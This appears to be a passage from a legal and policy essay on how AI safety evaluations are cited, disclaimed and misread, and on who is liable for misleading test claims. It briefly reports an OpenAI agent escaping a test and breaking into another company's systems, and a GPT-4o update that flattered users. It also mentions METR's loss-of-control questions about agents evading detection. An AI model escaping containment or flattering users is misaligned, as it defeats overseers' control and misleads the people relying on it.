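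For now, letting a regulator block models and publish its reasons seems to fit the evidence better than having it issue general approvals. Tests can already show that a particular model can do something dangerous, while nobody can yet show that a model has no serious flaw. But the public would have to guess about every model the regulator did not block, unless the law also required the regulator to publish which models it had tested and for what. The FRONTIER Act was still changing in the months before December. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, after an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into another company's systems (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

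## What a disclaimer does in law and who answers for a misleading claim

American federal law does not yet require anyone to approve an AI model before release, so people harmed by trusting a test result have to rely on older rules about careless statements and false advertising. Under these rules, the evaluator may owe no legal duty to a stranger who read its report, but the company that cited the report may have misled its customers. A disclaimer can fully protect the evaluator without protecting the company.

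### Auditors, bankers and surveyors

Negligent misstatement means carelessly giving wrong information to someone who relies on it and suffers a loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931, an accounting firm had certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer was worth about a million dollars when it was insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on a copy and lost its money. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for carelessness, because otherwise accountants could face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a claim for fraud, which could succeed if the accountants had not genuinely believed what they certified.

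AI evaluators have even more reason to fear unlimited liability, since anyone can download a METR report and millions of people may use the model it describes.

In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave strangers more protection. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, an advertising agency had its bank ask a client's bank, Heller, whether the client could pay its bills. Heller replied that the client could meet its ordinary business commitments, but gave this opinion "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges accepted that a person with special skill can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on their advice, even without a contract or a fee. But Heller had refused responsibility in the same letter, so it owed no duty.

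In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held that a disclaimer did not protect a surveyor from liability. A woman buying a modest house had paid for a valuation that her lender required. The surveyor missed an unsupported chimney and reported that the house needed no essential repairs. The chimney later collapsed. Both the application form and the report disclaimed responsibility, but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allowed such disclaimers only if they were reasonable. The Lords found this one unreasonable because the surveyor knew that she would probably rely on the report, the inspection was not difficult, and surveyors could insure themselves more easily than she could pay for a second survey. They suggested that the answer might differ for commercial property or very expensive homes.

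The 1977 Act also covers government departments, so a British court could ask whether UK AISI's disclaimer is reasonable. It probably is, because buyers of AI systems pay the institute nothing, the dangers it tests for are hard to detect, and one mistake could affect millions of people. Under the Act, no notice can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, but an injured person would still have to show that the institute owed them a duty of care. In the United States, Congress has barred most claims against the federal government for misrepresentation, which would protect the American testing centre even if its staff had been careless.

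### The Good Housekeeping seal

*Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), decided by the California Court of Appeal, is the American case most favourable to people who rely on an outside body's approval. A woman bought shoes carrying the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine published by Hearst. The same day, she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor while wearing them and was badly hurt. Hearst charged for advertising and for the use of the seal, and it told readers "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". The woman alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

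The court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead, reasoning that Hearst had "in effect loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes and therefore had to take ordinary care before issuing the seal. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The court replied that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested examiner with superior knowledge, so it could be liable for a careless opinion as well as a careless statement of fact. The seal promised only a replacement or refund for a defective product, but this did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury.

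The judges had to assume that her allegations were true, so they did not decide whether Hearst had been careless. They also refused to make Hearst liable for every defective pair, because its seal implied at most that it had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory.

Later decisions kept the rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that the magazine was not liable for merely running an advertisement, because it had not endorsed the product. *Levay v. AARP, Inc* (Tushnet, 2019) describes a case against AARP, an organisation for older Americans that let insurers use its name in their advertisements. The plaintiffs said they had believed the insurance was the best for seniors. AARP did endorse it, but the court considered "best" too vague to be a false statement.

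The California Court of Appeal gave the narrowest reading in *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc* (2021). Carol Leining had paid extra for chicken labelled "American Humane Certified". She alleged that the American Humane Association, a nonprofit that charged the producer for using its logo, certified birds raised under ordinary industry conditions. The court ruled that she could not sue the association, because she had lost only money. Under California law, members of the public can sue over a carelessly issued certificate if it leads to physical harm. If the loss is purely financial, the issuer is liable only to a limited group it meant to guide, and chicken buyers in general are too broad a group to qualify. The court cited an earlier case in which even emotional distress was not enough. This could matter for chatbots, where the harm is often psychological.

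| Case | Whose reliance the defendant expected | Who paid | What the defendant issued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | Lenders in general | The audited company | An audit certificate | Not liable for carelessness |
| *Hedley Byrne* | A particular business | Nobody | A letter "without responsibility" | Not liable |
| *Smith v. Bush* | A particular buyer | The buyer | A valuation with a disclaimer | Liable |
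| *Hanberry* | Shoppers in general | The advertiser | A seal of approval | Claim could proceed |
| *Leining* | Shoppers in general | The producer | A certification logo | No claim without physical harm |

A certifier is more likely to be liable if someone it knows of relies on its statement, or if it is paid. Payment from the seller can count against it too, because it then profits from encouraging sales. The form of the statement also matters, because an evaluator that reports how many attacks succeeded promises much less than one that says it is satisfied with the product.

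METR would be hard to sue under these principles. It accepts no fee, publishes its reports for everyone and warns readers not to treat them as formal oversight. A paid testing company that let a vendor print its verdict on the packaging would be in a position much like Hearst's. Most AI evaluators fall between the two, and the law on them is largely untested. Banks sued the security assessor Trustwave over the Target breach, for instance, but withdrew before a court could decide whether an assessor owed them anything.

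### When an advertiser says "tests prove"

A company that cites a test can face legal trouble even if the evaluator did everything right. American companies can sue a competitor for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The best-known case on test claims is *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), reprinted in Beebe's *Trademark Law* (2018). Quaker State had advertised that "tests prove" its motor oil protected engines better at startup than other leading brands did.

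Quaker State's tests showed that its oil reached engine parts faster, but not that it protected them better. In 1987 technicians found that the oil reached distant parts up to 100 seconds sooner than a generic oil, but they found no significant difference in metal debris from wear. They suspected that oil left over from the previous run was protecting the engine, so they burned it off between starts, and still found no significant difference. In 1991 they tested a cold engine, where Quaker State's oil took 345 seconds to arrive and four competitors took between 430 and 510, but they did not measure wear. Quaker State's expert argued that faster oil must protect better. The trial judge believed Castrol's experts, who said the leftover oil protected the engine until the new oil arrived, and ordered Quaker State to stop running the commercial while the case continued. The appeal court agreed.

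The appeal court also explained that what a competitor must prove depends on the advertiser's claim. If the advertiser claims only that its oil is better, the competitor must prove that it isn't. If the advertiser claims that tests prove it, the competitor only has to show that the tests do not establish the claim, either because they are unreliable or because they are reliable but don't support it. This second rule applies whether the advertiser refers to proof "explicitly or implicitly".

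If an AI developer cites a test of whether its model can write cyberattacks as proof that the model is safe, it does what Quaker State did. The test may be excellent, but safety involves much more than that one ability. A competitor could win a lawsuit over the claim without finding any dangerous answers from the model, and the evaluator's own disclaimer would be some of the competitor's best evidence.

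Claims that are true but misleading are harder to challenge. Beebe also reprints a case in which Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court called the slogan "puffery", a boast too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Papa John's had run advertisements about how it made its sauce and dough, which were factually true but suggested a difference in quality that the evidence did not support. These advertisements gave the slogan a more specific meaning. Pizza Hut still lost, because it could not show that the misleading message influenced what people bought. In a survey by Papa John's, 48% of people thought its ingredients were better than those of other national chains, but nobody could tell whether that opinion came from the advertisements or from eating the pizza.

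### The FTC and IntelliVision

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for a competitor to pay for a survey. It requires companies to have evidence for their factual claims before making them. Under the policy it adopted in 1984, a company that advertises a particular kind of proof must have at least the proof it advertises. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) quotes another part of the policy, in which the FTC expects companies to be aware of reasonable interpretations of their advertisements and to have evidence for those as well.

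Ferguson was writing about IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software for home security systems. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and created variants of those pictures.

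IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's public results showed that error rates varied with sex and region of birth, and that the company was not among the 100 best on one important error, failing to match two pictures of the same person. Biometric Update notes that another IntelliVision algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two other NIST categories, but those better rankings hardly support a claim to be among the most accurate. NIST had not approved or rejected the software, but the FTC could compare NIST's published measurements with the company's advertising.

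Ferguson supported the charge about bias but did not want the FTC to define the word. Bias might mean unequal error rates, discriminatory intentions or carelessness in training, and he considered the choice open to philosophical and political dispute. But IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, so he thought the company needed evidence for every reasonable meaning, including equal error rates. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls a model "safe" without saying from what would need evidence for every reasonable meaning of "safe".

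IntelliVision settled, so the allegations never went to trial. The FTC announced the final order on January 14, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing", according to the FTC, and each violation of such an order could cost up to $51,744. In April 2025 the agency brought a similar case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general writing. Its case against Evolv also concerned performance claims that the agency said the company could not support.

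The FTC's approach has limits. In a dissent about advertisements for Lyft drivers' earnings, Ferguson pointed out that a company is not liable when people unreasonably misread "a scrupulously honest claim". How far the agency can go in finding implied claims is now in dispute. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI marketing which, as Tech Policy Press describes it, treats general promises of accuracy as implying that a chatbot's output is free of bias. Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the agency, objected that it had read the same promise into different companies' slogans. He argued that the FTC should need evidence of how consumers understand an implied claim unless the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself.

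### What developers tell investors

Under securities law, a company that sells shares to the public can also be liable for a false statement in its registration statement, or for leaving out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. The AI developer Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's own technology.

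In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down this danger. By his account, Anthropic is prepared to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, but will take other steps to control the pace of AI development only if the whole industry does. The commitment to embedded evaluators may reassure investors about oversight, but it doesn't give them any evaluation results.

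Citing a test result would raise a problem that came up with credit ratings in 2010. Companies must get experts' consent before citing them, and the rating agencies refused because consenting would have made them liable. AI evaluators would probably refuse too, since an evaluator such as METR would have little reason to accept liability to shareholders. It is unsettled whether an AI evaluator counts as an expert under these rules, particularly when it wrote the report for another purpose.

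A company might avoid the consent requirement by naming evaluators without quoting them. In describing how it identifies risks, Anthropic lists UK AISI, the American testing centre and METR among the independent organisations it has worked with on additional testing. A similar sentence in a prospectus would be true, but investors might assume the results were good.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. For instance, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if its lawyers have advised the opposite. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells investors it believes its model is safe may have to disclose that an outside evaluator with good access disagreed. The omission would have to be important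 in context, and investors don't expect a company to report every dissenting view. A general warning about catastrophic risk may not make up for leaving out a specific finding.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general can challenge safety claims under consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, accusing the company of ignoring warnings from experts while "falsely assuring users it was safe" (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites social media posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements saying it can diagnose crop problems or help people manage their health. The state objects that the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

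Most of these are general promises, and few mention a test. One that does is OpenAI's statement that on realistic data science tasks, its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin". To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the complaint cites a study by broadcasters in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. The study is good evidence against a broad promise of reliability, but it does not contradict a result about data science. Under the *Castrol* rule, a challenger would have to show that the data science test did not support OpenAI's claim.

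A group of states has also been investigating the safety of ChatGPT's users. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that several of them had subpoenaed OpenAI as it prepared to go public, and that the company promised to respond "constructively".

Some states may also argue that OpenAI did not test enough. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, discusses the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew after four days. On this theory, releasing a product designed to win users' approval at the expense of accuracy, without adequate testing, could be an unfair practice regardless of what the company had told its users. If courts accepted this, a developer that tested little could not protect itself by making few claims. But courts would have to decide how much testing is adequate without an agreed standard.

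### "Safe for schools"

Suppose a government institute tests a chatbot's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and publishes the results with a disclaimer. The developer then puts the phrases "Tested by a government institute" and "Safe for schools" side by side in its advertising. The first phrase is true. A school buys the chatbot, which gives a pupil dangerous medical advice, and the pupil falls ill.

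The school would probably lose if it sued the institute to recover the money it had spent. The institute didn't deal with the school, took no fee from it and disclaimed any opinion on whether the chatbot suited a particular purpose. An American institute would also have the protection that Congress gives the federal government against such claims.

The pupil would have a better claim against a private evaluator that had sold the developer a "safe for schools" seal. The rule behind the Good Housekeeping decision covers physical harm to other people whom the careless party should have expected to be in danger, so it might be enough that the school relied on the seal, even if the pupil did not. However, a private evaluator that had only published a report about cyberattacks could answer that it had never said anything about medical advice. No court seems to have decided a case like this about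 an AI evaluation.

A competing developer could sue under the Lanham Act. Its success would depend on whether the two phrases together imply that the government's tests prove the chatbot safe for schools. If they do, the competitor should win easily, because tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons cannot prove that. If they don't, the competitor would have to prove that the chatbot is unsafe for schools, or show through a survey or similar evidence that the advertisement misleads buyers. The chatbot's developer might call "safe for schools" puffery, but it is a claim about a basic quality for a specific use, so it is much less vague than "better pizza".

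The FTC would have the simplest case. A reasonable school could take "safe for schools" to mean that the chatbot keeps harmful material from children, protects their data, or gives reliable advice to someone who is ill. The developer would need evidence for each of these meanings, and the institute's report contains none. The FTC might also argue that the advertisement implies government approval. That argument is less certain because the developer wrote only "tested", and on Sayyed's view the agency might first need evidence of how schools understand the word.

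The developer could add, in equally large print, that the institute had not assessed whether the chatbot was suitable for children. This would probably defeat the claim that it implied government approval, but the developer would still need its own evidence for "safe for schools". Linking to the institute's disclaimer would help much less, because few buyers would follow the link and the FTC generally judges an advertisement by its overall impression.

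If the two phrases appeared in a prospectus, investors would also have to show that the false impression mattered to the value of the shares. It probably would matter for a company that sells mainly to schools, but it might not for a large developer with one small education product.

New laws could change some of these answers. Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, a certificate from an approved private body could have helped the developer defend itself against the pupil's claim. Anthropic (2026) argued in June that complying with a federal AI regime should not by itself give a company immunity or a "safe harbor" under state law. If Congress adopted that position, the developer could pass every federal test and still face the pupil's claim in state court.

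## Measures against misreading and how they have worked

A lawsuit over a misleading claim usually comes after buyers have relied on it. Evaluators can act earlier by restricting how companies use the evaluators' names, writing reports that are harder to misquote, or correcting false claims in public. Other proposals would change how much checking supports a result, or who chooses and pays the tester.

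### Rules on using the tester's name

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs every year, lets organisations test search software on the same documents and queries. Participants must first sign TREC's agreement on publishing results. It bans using the results in advertisements or in press releases to organisations with national coverage. Marketing material may mention results only if the claims are accurate, name the measures used and refer readers to the full proceedings. NIST can exclude a participant that breaks the agreement. TREC also tells newcomers in its guide that there is no such thing as "winning" TREC.

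The best-known breach involved Recommind, which sold software for finding relevant documents in lawsuits. After the 2011 tests, Recommind announced in an information sheet that it had "dominated TREC 2011" and had the highest accuracy on all three topics. The sheet was later filed in court as an attachment to *Declaration of Paul J. Neale in Support of Plaintiffs' Reply* (Neale, 2012). Neale was an expert for the plaintiffs, who objected to how their opponents planned to use the software.

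A Recommind employee had told the court that the software had scored above 60% in one category. Neale replied that these scores were "hypothetical", calculated afterwards for the best possible conditions. In a draft of TREC's report, the same run actually scored 24.7% and found only 25.8% of the relevant documents. The draft was preliminary, and Neale was working for the other side. But Recommind's own statements were hard to reconcile. The employee dismissed TREC as "an academic exercise, rather than a real-world review", while the company used the information sheet to praise its results "in a real-world scenario".

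The official report, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012), explains that the results could not be used to rank products because teams put in very different amounts of work. Six teams spent ten hours or less reviewing documents in each round, while Recommind spent 150 hours in one round and 500 in another. The organisers also reported that they had barred one participant for advertising invalid comparisons. According to Nelson's *TREC Document Review Project* (2012), Recommind confirmed that the organisers had asked it to stay out of the 2012 tests. Its marketing chief said the company had not decided whether to take part anyway, and TREC then cancelled that year's legal tests. The penalty therefore had little effect on Recommind in 2012, and the company's claims had already reached customers and a court.

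The agreement also binds only those who sign it. Dimm, who writes about document-review software, found a vendor that had not taken part in 2009 comparing its own tests favourably with that year's results. TREC does not accept responsibility for claims that participants make in breach of the agreement.

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, also runs MLPerf, which tests how fast AI hardware and software run. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to put the word "unverified" next to any score they publish that MLCommons has not reviewed. Companies must not imply that MLCommons endorses their products, and they have three business days to take down material that breaks the rules. MLCommons can also name a violator publicly, refuse its future submissions or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

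The label "unverified" can survive in news coverage because a journalist can keep one adjective more easily than a paragraph of caveats. When AIwire (2025) reported that Nvidia's largest system had processed nearly 900,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, it called this "an unverified submission". But the same sentence added that no other system had come close, so the article still used the unreviewed figure in a ranking.

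The rules for AILuminate are stricter. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publish only official results, with the benchmark's version and language, the name of the system and the date they looked up the grade. This prevents companies from advertising good scores on practice tests, but also prevents critics from publishing bad ones. A company can still practise privately with the automated grader that MLCommons uses for the official test, and submit its model once it expects a good grade.

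The guidelines also do little to explain what a grade means. In MLCommons's sample sentence, an imaginary chatbot "achieved a top-level grade of 'Very Good'" on a particular version of the benchmark. A company that copies this sentence does not have to mention that the benchmark covers only exchanges of one prompt and one response, so it can follow every rule and still give a buyer the impression that the chatbot is safe.

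Government institutes could put similar terms in their access agreements, much as NVLAP already requires warnings on laboratory reports. The terms would have to cover any mention of the tester, because Anthropic's 2024 announcement named two institutes without giving a result. They would also need a rule like MLPerf's ban on publishing results before the official date, since that announcement appeared four weeks before the institutes' disclaimer. An obvious place for such terms would be NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, because developers will want to quote good grades. NIST launched it in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The main drawback is that developers who dislike the terms can refuse voluntary testing. The terms also wouldn't bind journalists.

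### Reports that are hard to misquote

Evaluators can also write the limits into the finding itself, so that anyone who copies the finding copies the limits too. Some experimental evidence on this comes from health news. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) report a trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They suggested adding an explicit caveat about cause and effect to some of the releases, chosen at random. Caveats appeared in 15% of the news resulting from those releases and 10% of the news from the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

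The weak result is partly explained by press officers, who often dropped the suggested caveat. When the release kept the caveat, only about 20% of news stories included it, and when the release left it out, almost no journalist added one. This comparison is no longer randomized, because press officers decided which caveats to keep. Releases with caveats got about as much coverage as those without, so evaluators can probably include caveats without losing coverage.

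A separate sentence of caution is easy to cut. A clean result would be harder to strip if the limit were part of the grammar of the main claim, as in this invented example:

"In a two-week test that misses about four in ten dangerous models, ExampleChat 2 (March 3 version, public filters on) gave no serious help with biological weapons. The institute did not test other risks or later versions, and has not judged whether the model is safe to release."

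Either sentence could appear alone without suggesting approval. The first also gives the test's detection power, about 0.6, so a reader who started with a 20% probability of a serious flaw could lower it to about 9%.

The evaluator would have to measure that detection power on models known to have the dangerous ability, as Kaur recommends, and ten runs would not be enough. If the test found the ability in six of them, its true detection power could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but expert red-teaming is too slow and expensive to repeat a hundred times. An evaluator that honestly reports missing four cases in ten would also sound worse than a competitor that misses eight in ten but reports nothing, so developers might prefer the competitor unless every evaluator has to report detection power.

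A longer report could list the claims that the result does and does not support. For ExampleChat 2, the developer could say that a named team tried for two weeks and failed to get dangerous biological help, but not that the chatbot is suitable for schools or that the institute approved its release. Journalists and competitors could check advertisements against this list. Shoppers might ignore it, as they mostly ignore the disclaimers on dietary supplements.

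Version names and expiry dates are meant to stop people from applying old test results to a product that has since changed. A fixed expiry date is easy to print but arbitrary, since a developer may change a model the day after the test or leave it alone for a year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose "living assessments", whose findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The developer would have to tell the evaluator about new tools, filters and updates. Some results would lapse within days, which is inconvenient, but such results would be a poor basis for a one-year contract even if they had no expiry rule.

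Full publication would let readers check the summary against the evidence. Suppliers restrict who can read SOC 2 reports, but most AI evaluations could be public once evaluators had removed attack details and trade secrets. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic offers a partial solution. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing and on which points, though not the missing evidence itself.

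### The right to publish and to answer back

Clear reports do not help if a developer can suppress them or misdescribe them without being contradicted. Government bodies have had some success in correcting companies publicly. NHTSA told Tesla to stop making its injury claim within ten days of the claim's publication, and Evolv changed its wording after talking to the NPSA. Neither agency depended on the company for access, but nonprofit evaluators usually depend on developers for it, so a public correction is riskier for them.

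METR published a post asking people not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. The post corrected a general impression rather than a particular advertisement, and it could only help people who found it.

METR's contractual position has improved since then. Anthropic still had a veto over Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August 2026 risk report. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its own risk assessments.

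*Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes terms under which Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's assessments and can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into each category, which Neely considers the main weakness. In its November assessment, METR could disclose how heavily Anthropic had redacted the evidence and quote the company's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked the whole document.

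Access and the right to answer are more useful together, as a dispute over one number shows. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

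Anthropic's sentence was literally true, so an outsider who had only the public report could not have corrected it. METR had seen the private version of the report and was free to publish its objection, but the correction came about three months after the original claim. Many people who read the claim will have missed the correction.

Closer access may also lead readers to trust an embedded evaluator more than its independence justifies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from an audit of Anthropic.

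Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. Anthropic's loss of its veto answers part of the criticism, but the company can still end the arrangement, and METR staff still have the same friendships. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators' independence include that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but do not cover friendships. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it will publish unwelcome conclusions, but they give it no power over what the company does next.

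### Levels of assurance

Buyers often treat all outside tests as equal because they cannot easily tell a quick check from a deep investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
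| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across systems, internal processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, a few weeks of access to a model before release would be AAL-1 at best. METR's work inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the kind of questions that need deeper access because testing the released model alone cannot answer them, such as what a developer's internal incidents reveal, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

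The proposal has wide support among people who evaluate AI. Its authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and people who work at METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and several universities. The paper says that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim and that their employers do not necessarily endorse it. Some work for organisations that could be hired as auditors, so they have an interest in more auditing as well as experience of it.

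The levels would block one misreading but could easily cause another, because "AAL-3" sounds like a grade for the model, just as "SOC 2" sounds like a certificate. A level describes the depth of the audit, and an auditor working at AAL-4 could conclude that a company is dangerous. Anthropic already uses similar labels, such as ASL-3, but a higher ASL means a more dangerous model that needs stricter safeguards, not a more thorough audit. Companies should at least have to print the auditor's conclusion next to the level.

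Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. That would give developers a strong reason to accept scrutiny, but AALs would then also be valuable simply because governments required them, like the credit ratings that Partnoy described as regulatory licences. Removing ratings from American rules took years, so a government that writes AALs into its contracts should decide beforehand what would make it stop trusting an auditor.

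### When a certificate is worse than a disclaimer

Certification against a standard would remove much of the guesswork. A certifier would judge the evidence, state which requirements the system met and withdraw the certificate if the system changed. Evaluators could probably write a usable standard now for a narrow requirement, such as that a chatbot tell users it is an AI, but they could not write one for "no serious flaw".

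The main objection is that people are less careful when they see a certificate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, an outside test finds half of these, and buyers avoid every model that fails. Suppose also that buyers who run their own checks catch 60% of the remaining flawed models.

| Situation | Flawed models that buyers accept |
|---|---|
| No outside test, buyers check for themselves | 80 |
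| Outside test with clear limits, buyers also check | 40 |
| Outside test issued as a certificate, buyers stop checking | 100 |

The same outside test halves the number of flaws buyers accept when they understand its limits, but leaves them worse off than having no outside test when they stop checking because of it. TRUSTe's seal had a further problem because less trustworthy websites were more likely to carry it.

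But the calculation depends on what buyers can check. A school can test whether a chatbot gives its pupils sensible answers, and a weak certificate might lead it to skip that useful test. The school can't test whether the chatbot helps with biological weapons, so it has no test of its own to skip. In that case, buyers accept 200 flawed models without an outside test and 100 with either the report or the certificate. A certificate might even do better than a report if a law keeps models that fail off the market. The case for certification is therefore strongest for dangers that buyers can't test for themselves, provided somebody has measured how much the certifier's test misses. That is often hardest to measure for these same dangers.

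### Who chooses and pays the tester

All these measures work less well if a developer can pick a lenient tester. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, run with the state regulator.

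For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every reported violation was genuine, auditors caught only about 12% of the plants that broke the limit. A clean audit should therefore have lowered the estimated chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%, making it nearly worthless as evidence of compliance.

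Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The same auditing firms reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants that still hired them directly, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms. The more honest audits also led plants to reduce their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

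The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund, the repeat checks or the bonuses. Evidence from other industries also suggests that who pays the auditor matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

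In an AI version, developers could pay a levy and an independent body could assign the evaluators. A second team would repeat part of each test, or the body would sometimes send evaluators a model with a planted flaw. Developers could no longer commission four tests and publish only one pass. Brundage and colleagues support several related safeguards: standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for an auditor, disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that oversees the auditors.

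This would be harder to do for AI testing than for pollution measurement. Gujarat had a legal limit, and a second team could measure the same chimney, whereas two competent red teams may honestly disagree about what a model can do. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and for some dangers there may be only two or three. Changing who pays would do little for METR, which accepts no fee but depends on being given access, so a law guaranteeing access would matter more than a central fund. The Gujarat auditors had also been reporting false numbers, while most of the AI results discussed here were accurate but incomplete. Assigning a different tester would not have restored a disclaimer that a journalist left out.

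### Strength of the evidence

The measures with the best evidence are not the ones that AI evaluators have tried.

| Measure | Step it acts on | Best evidence | Use with AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment and pay | Choice of tester | Randomised experiment on pollution audits | None |
| Caveats in announcements | Retelling by journalists | Randomised trial in health news, with a weak result | Occasional, effect never measured |
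| Right to publish and answer | Suppression and misleading claims | Individual cases, including METR | Since October 2026 on stronger terms |
| Rules on the tester's name | The developer's announcement | Individual cases from TREC and MLPerf | MLCommons benchmarks |
| Certification | The buyer's judgement | Mixed results in other industries | No general standard |
| Published detection power and automatic expiry | Overconfidence and outdated results | Reasoning only | Almost none |
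| Assurance levels | Confusion about the depth of a test | Reasoning only | Proposal |

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures changes what people believe after reading an AI evaluation. A test of wording would be cheap. Researchers could randomly assign officials who buy software to read differently worded summaries of the same clean result, then ask each official whether the institute had approved the model. If half of those who read the usual summary thought it had, and a better summary cut this to 35%, about 170 readers per version would give researchers a good chance of detecting the difference.
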